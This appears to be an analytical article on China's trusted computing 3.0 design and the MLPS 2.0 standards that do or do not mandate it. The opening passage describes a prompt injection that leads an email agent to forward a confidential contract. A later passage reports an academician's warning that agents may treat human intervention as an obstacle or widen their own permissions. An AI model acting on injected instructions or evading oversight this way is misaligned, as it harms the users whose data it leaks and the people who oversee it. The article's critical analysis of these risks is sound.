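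The article claims that the policy engine can directly block prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. This claim goes too far. Suppose an agent that answers a company's email receives a message with a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract. Reading the message is part of the agent's job, and neither its program nor its weights have changed, so every hash is correct. A rule that forbids the agent to open contracts would prevent the leak, although the agent would still have acted on the attacker's instruction. But if the agent needs contracts for its work and may email outsiders, the TSB would have to judge whether this particular email was appropriate to send. Hashes and simple permissions cannot make that judgement because it depends on what the messages mean.

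To support its case, 看点时报 cites a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure that it says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 8 April 2026. The article describes four aims in the note and matches each with a feature of trusted computing 3.0: safety with the hardware root, reliability with continuous measurement, explainability with audit logs, and privacy with encryption. It quotes nothing from NIST about Shen's design. The matching is also loose, because an audit log can record that a model rejected a loan application but doesn't explain why.

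Other Chinese engineers have described risks that arise when the computer is working as intended. At a conference in November 2026, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, warned that agents can take actions that people neither want nor authorised, even when the technology has no defect (Guangming Online, *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险*, 2026). An agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints may treat human intervention as an obstacle. Fang proposed that AI systems should not rewrite their ultimate goals, approve their own evolution, build self-sustaining cycles of expansion or widen their own permissions.

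A TPCM could help enforce the limit on permissions, provided the agent cannot change the policy. It might also block a model that had been altered without approval. It has no obvious way to detect whether an unaltered model is pursuing the wrong goal, because the approved weights produce the same hash however the model behaves.

The phrase "active immunity" does not always refer to Shen's design. Wu Hequan, another Academy member, said in 2026 that digital security in the age of agents would be impossible without active immunity. *Economic Daily*'s *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) shows that he meant a broad programme of prediction, defence, detection, response and recovery, with security systems that can perceive and adapt, so his statement is not an endorsement of the TPCM.

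Wu Jiangxing, also of the Academy, takes a different view of what engineers can guarantee. In a January 2026 talk in Chengdu, reported by Ma (2026) in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, he argued that the computers and operating systems that AI runs on execute stored programs, and that nobody can completely remove the weaknesses in their design, so the limits of their security remain uncertain. He was speaking about AI in general, and Ma's report does not mention Shen.

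Like Wu, Shen accepts that designers will always leave flaws, but he expects a protection system to keep those flaws from affecting the computation. Wu's premise raises a problem for that expectation, although Wu did not apply it this way, because a TPCM also runs stored programs and so will have weaknesses of its own. A separate protection system can make an attack harder, since the attacker may need to defeat two systems, but it does not rid either of exploitable flaws.

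Wu added that most current problems with AI involve no attacker, so exercises in which one team attacks a system and another defends it are of little help in most AI applications. Wu proposes building safety into a system's structure instead of relying on later repairs, and creating credible standards for testing it, modelled on the car industry's quality and safety regime.

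## What Chinese standards require

China has three layers of documents on trusted computing. National standards describe the components, such as the TPCM and the TSB. The standards for MLPS 2.0 set out how organisations should protect their systems. An industry alliance adds detailed specifications for products.

A standard's prefix shows its status. GB marks a mandatory national standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one (the T stands for 推荐). GM/T marks a recommended standard for cryptography, and T/ marks a document from an association. GB 17859-1999, which defines the five protection levels, is mandatory, but the main standards on trusted computing are all GB/T.

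A recommended standard can still be hard to avoid. Article 23 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires network operators to follow the multi-level scheme in protecting their systems. The article lists duties such as guarding against viruses and intrusions and keeping network logs for at least six months, but it does not mention trusted computing.

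In practice, the police press operators to follow the standards. The Ministry of Public Security's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020) tells operators to base their defences on the national MLPS standards. Operators of systems at level 2 or above must register them with the police. From level 3, they must also hire an approved body to assess the system every year and send the assessment report to the police. Regulators can write versions of the standards for their own industries, as the China Securities Regulatory Commission did for securities and futures firms in *证券期货业网络安全等级保护基本要求* (2021). A buyer can also make any standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

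### The component standards

Four national standards cover the main parts of the design:

- GB/T 29827-2013 covers the functions and interfaces of a trusted motherboard. It is the oldest of the four, but the industry alliance's 2025 specification still relies on it for the order in which the chain of trust forms.
- GB/T 29829-2022 covers the platform that supplies cryptography to the other parts. An earlier edition dates from 2013.
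- GB/T 37935-2019 covers the TSB.
- GB/T 40650-2021 covers the TPCM, and took effect on 1 May 2022.

The last of these, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Trusted computing specification* (2021), describes the TPCM's place in the computer and its interfaces to the host, the TSB, the management centre and the cryptographic module. It also covers access control, audit, physical protection and self-checks. The standard allows a TPCM to be disabled, after which it accepts only queries and the command to enable it again. A disabled TPCM presumably protects nothing, so a buyer would want to know who can disable it.

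Shen's personal role in these standards is harder to document than the influence of his ideas. He is not among the named drafters of the TPCM standard, but Beijing University of Technology, where he leads a group, is one of its 16 drafting organisations, along with HTTC, Alibaba, Inspur and the chip company Huada Semiconductor. This fits the university's statement that the group's research led to national standards, but it does not show which provisions came from Shen.

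The State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023) replaced a 2012 version and took effect in June 2024. In February 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee opened a two-month consultation on a revision of GB/T 36639, which covers trusted computing platforms for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on draft revised national standard* (2026).

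### "May" or "shall"?

None of the component standards requires an organisation to buy a TPCM. The argument that trusted computing is compulsory in China rests mainly on the MLPS 2.0 baseline, GB/T 22239-2019, *Baseline for classified protection of cybersecurity*, which replaced a 2008 version. The baseline contains clauses on "trusted verification" (可信验证) for communication equipment, network edge devices, and computing devices such as servers.

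The clauses ask for more at each level. For computing devices they run as follows:

| Level | What the device may verify | Checks while applications run | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Boot program and system programs | None specified | An alarm if verification fails |
| **2** | Also important settings and applications | None specified | Also an audit record, sent to the security management centre |
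| **3** | Same as level 2 | At key stages of execution | Same as level 2 |
| **4** | Same as level 2 | At all stages of execution | Also correlation with other events |

The baseline does not cover level 5, which has special arrangements of its own.

At every level, the clause on trusted verification begins with 可基于可信根, "may, on the basis of a root of trust". In Chinese standards 可 means "may" and 应 means "shall". The choice of 可 is probably deliberate, because neighbouring clauses use 应. At level 1, for instance, operators *shall* protect data from alteration in transit, identify users who log in and install software against malicious code, but they *may* carry out trusted verification. Read literally, the clauses permit trusted verification and describe what it should cover, but do not require it.

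The baseline's separate clause on malicious code is stronger evidence of compulsion. At level 4, which applies to systems whose failure would do very serious harm, operators shall use an "active-immunity trusted verification mechanism" (主动免疫可信验证机制) to identify intrusions and viruses promptly and block them. The wording is Shen's own, and the clause makes it a requirement with the verb 应 ("shall"). At level 3, operators can choose between such a mechanism and other technical measures against malicious code. At levels 1 and 2, they need only antivirus software or something equivalent.

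The companion standard for system designers, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements of security design for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019), is also stricter than the baseline. In its English translation, computing nodes "shall" carry out trusted verification from power-on until the operating system starts, even at level 1. The "shall" is probably deliberate, because the translator uses "may" elsewhere, for example for integrity checks on stored data at level 2. An engineer who follows the design standard would therefore include a function that the baseline treats as optional.

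The design standard and the malicious code clause at level 4 support the claim that MLPS 2.0 mandates trusted computing, but the baseline's trusted verification clauses do not mandate it.

The Ministry of Public Security added political support in its 2020 opinions, which encourage operators of critical infrastructure to put trusted computing at the core of their defences, along with cryptography, artificial intelligence and big data analysis, and to improve their capacity for "active immunity". The ministry does not specify in that passage which hardware they should use.

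### Does it have to be a TPCM?

The trusted verification clauses refer only to a "root of trust", so a computer with a TPM could qualify. At level 1, measured boot might be enough if a remote server checked the TPM's reports and raised an alarm when a value was wrong. Levels 3 and 4 would need additional software, because a TPM does not check running applications. The phrase "active immunity" at level 4 fits the TPCM design better, although that clause does not name a TPCM either.

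The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance defines the root of trust more narrowly, as the TPCM, the TCM and the TSB together. ZTCIA (2026), its draft on layered defence for companies offering online services, repeats this definition. If this definition governed the MLPS clauses, a TPM would never qualify. But an association cannot decide what a term means in a national standard by defining it in its own documents, and China's national architecture standard lets even a TPCM use a TPM for its cryptography.

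Cryptography is more tightly regulated than the choice of module. The ministry's opinions require systems at level 3 and above to use compliant cryptographic products and to have their use of those products assessed separately. An operator who relies on a foreign TPM might therefore satisfy the wording on trusted verification but not the cryptography rules.

### What assessors do about a missing function

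Although the clause uses "may", assessors still check for the function. At level 1, the assessment standard, *网络安全等级保护测评要求* (2019) (GB/T 28448-2019), requires them to check whether the equipment verifies its boot program and system programs from a root of trust, and whether it raises an alarm when verification fails. Unless the equipment does both, the assessor records the item as unmet or only partly met, so an operator can in effect lose marks for leaving out an optional function.

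The consequences depend on how serious the assessor considers the gap. In 2019 the Zhongguancun Information Security Evaluation Alliance, a different body from the trusted computing alliance, circulated a draft guide to the failings that assessors may rate as high risk, *网络安全等级保护测评高风险判定指引*. It lists 80 items, including computer rooms that anyone can enter, default passwords and missing backups. Failure to meet the trusted verification clauses is not on the list. According to the draft, the list cannot cover every case, so an assessor could still rate a missing function as high risk, but would have to justify the rating without relying on the guide.

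The draft does include the level 4 clause on active immunity. Under this item, an assessor may report a high risk if a Windows computer has no antivirus software or if its virus database is more than a month out of date. The recommended remedy is to install and regularly update antivirus software, one of the "old three" that Shen wants to move beyond. An up-to-date virus scanner would be enough to avoid a high-risk finding here, even on a machine with no trusted computing hardware.

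If a level 3 payment server had current antivirus software and compliant cryptography but no trusted verification, the assessor would mark the verification items as unmet, but the draft guide would give no specific reason to call this a high risk. If the same operator used cryptographic products that broke the national rules, the guide would allow a high-risk finding and list no compensating measure. Operators therefore have a much stronger reason to get their cryptography approved than to install a TPCM.

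### Checking that verification works

An item marked as met is not necessarily strong evidence that the control works. The assessment standard, GB/T 28448-2019, distinguishes examination, in which assessors observe and analyse documents, equipment and settings, from testing, in which they use set methods or tools to produce a result and compare it with the expected one. It requires only examination for trusted verification at level 1, so an assessor need not install an altered boot loader to see whether the alarm goes off. The standard requires stronger methods and wider coverage at higher levels.

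Engineers working on automated tests for roots of trust have complained that MLPS 2.0 sets clear requirements for trusted verification but that methods and tools for testing it are lacking. Their system combines simulated scenarios, exhaustive tests, automated scripts and output read directly from the hardware's serial port. It tests whether the TPCM's resources are isolated, whether the chain of trust forms correctly and whether active measurement works. These are the right things to test, but passing would show that a product has the specified functions, not how many real attacks it would stop.

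The TPCM standard has a chapter on how to confirm that a module meets its requirements. This still seems to leave a gap for assessors, who have to judge a complete system, often with equipment from several manufacturers, in a limited time.

### The alliance's specifications and Huawei's certificate

The trusted computing alliance tries to close another gap, between the general requirements in national standards and the decisions a server maker has to make. The TPCM standard requires the TPCM to run before any other component in the computer. The alliance's specification for TPCMs built into a server's management controller, T/ZTCIA 005-2025, turns this into a start-up sequence, a division of tasks and sample commands. It also requires a new round of measurement when either the host or the protection system restarts by itself. The alliance published the specification on 1 April 2025, and it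 took effect three months later.

Ten organisations drafted the specification, including the alliance, Beijing University of Technology, Huawei, HTTC, Inspur, the processor company Phytium and the testing company Zhejiang Dong'an. Zhang Jianbiao and Huang Jianhui are listed as drafters of both this document and the national TPCM standard. Such overlap is normal in technical standards, since the people who build a technology know it best, but it also means that companies selling TPCM products helped define what a TPCM should be.

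Huawei says its Kunpeng servers hold an "enhanced-level" certificate, in the top security tier of trusted computing 3.0. The company does not name the certifier, the standard or the date, or describe the tests. The alliance's general product specification, T/ZTCIA 001-2023, would be an obvious basis for such a certificate, but Huawei does not mention it in this connection. Without these details, a buyer cannot tell whether an independent laboratory attacked the product or somebody checked a list of its features.

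Certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, are easier to examine. The sec-certs database lists one that the Dutch scheme issued in November 2022 for a version of Huawei's management controller software, and one that the French scheme issued in April 2024 for a TPM 2.0 chip. Each entry gives the exact version and links to the certificate and evaluation report. Huawei's Dutch certificate is not the trusted computing 3.0 certification and should not count as evidence about the TPCM.

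### Domestic control and its cost

China has a separate system partly for security and partly because its policy seeks technology that is 自主可控, "independent and controllable", so that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers for cryptography and chips. This matters especially for a root of trust, because nothing else in the computer checks it. A government that doubts a foreign manufacturer cannot easily rule out a hidden weakness in the manufacturer's chips.

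The alliance's specification requires both the host and the protection system to use measurement algorithms that comply with the national cryptography authority's rules. TPM 2.0 can support Chinese algorithms, so using them does not in itself require a new kind of module. A Chinese standard for the module also gives Chinese institutions control over its functions and future revisions. The standard does not make the module secure, and a buyer who replaces a foreign TPM with a domestic TPCM has to trust a different manufacturer and still needs evidence that its product works.

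Manufacturers and software developers have to support more than one system. Lenovo's *Enable TPM*, a page of server documentation, states that customers in mainland China cannot use the integrated TPM but can add a card with either a TCM or a TPM. For another model, Lenovo offers mainland customers only a TPM 2.0 card. According to the documentation for both models, a wrong TPM setting after a board replacement can leave the board unusable. A company with offices in several countries may therefore need different hardware and maintenance procedures for otherwise identical servers.

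Similar problems arise in software, because a program that expects to read a TPM's registers or request its signed reports will not automatically work with a TPCM, which has its own commands. Huawei, whose Kunpeng hardware can support either kind of module, has also stayed involved in international trusted computing work. In May 2022, the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022) presented Huawei's open-source software for remote attestation on Kunpeng servers. A large manufacturer can afford to support both systems, but a small software company may have to choose one.
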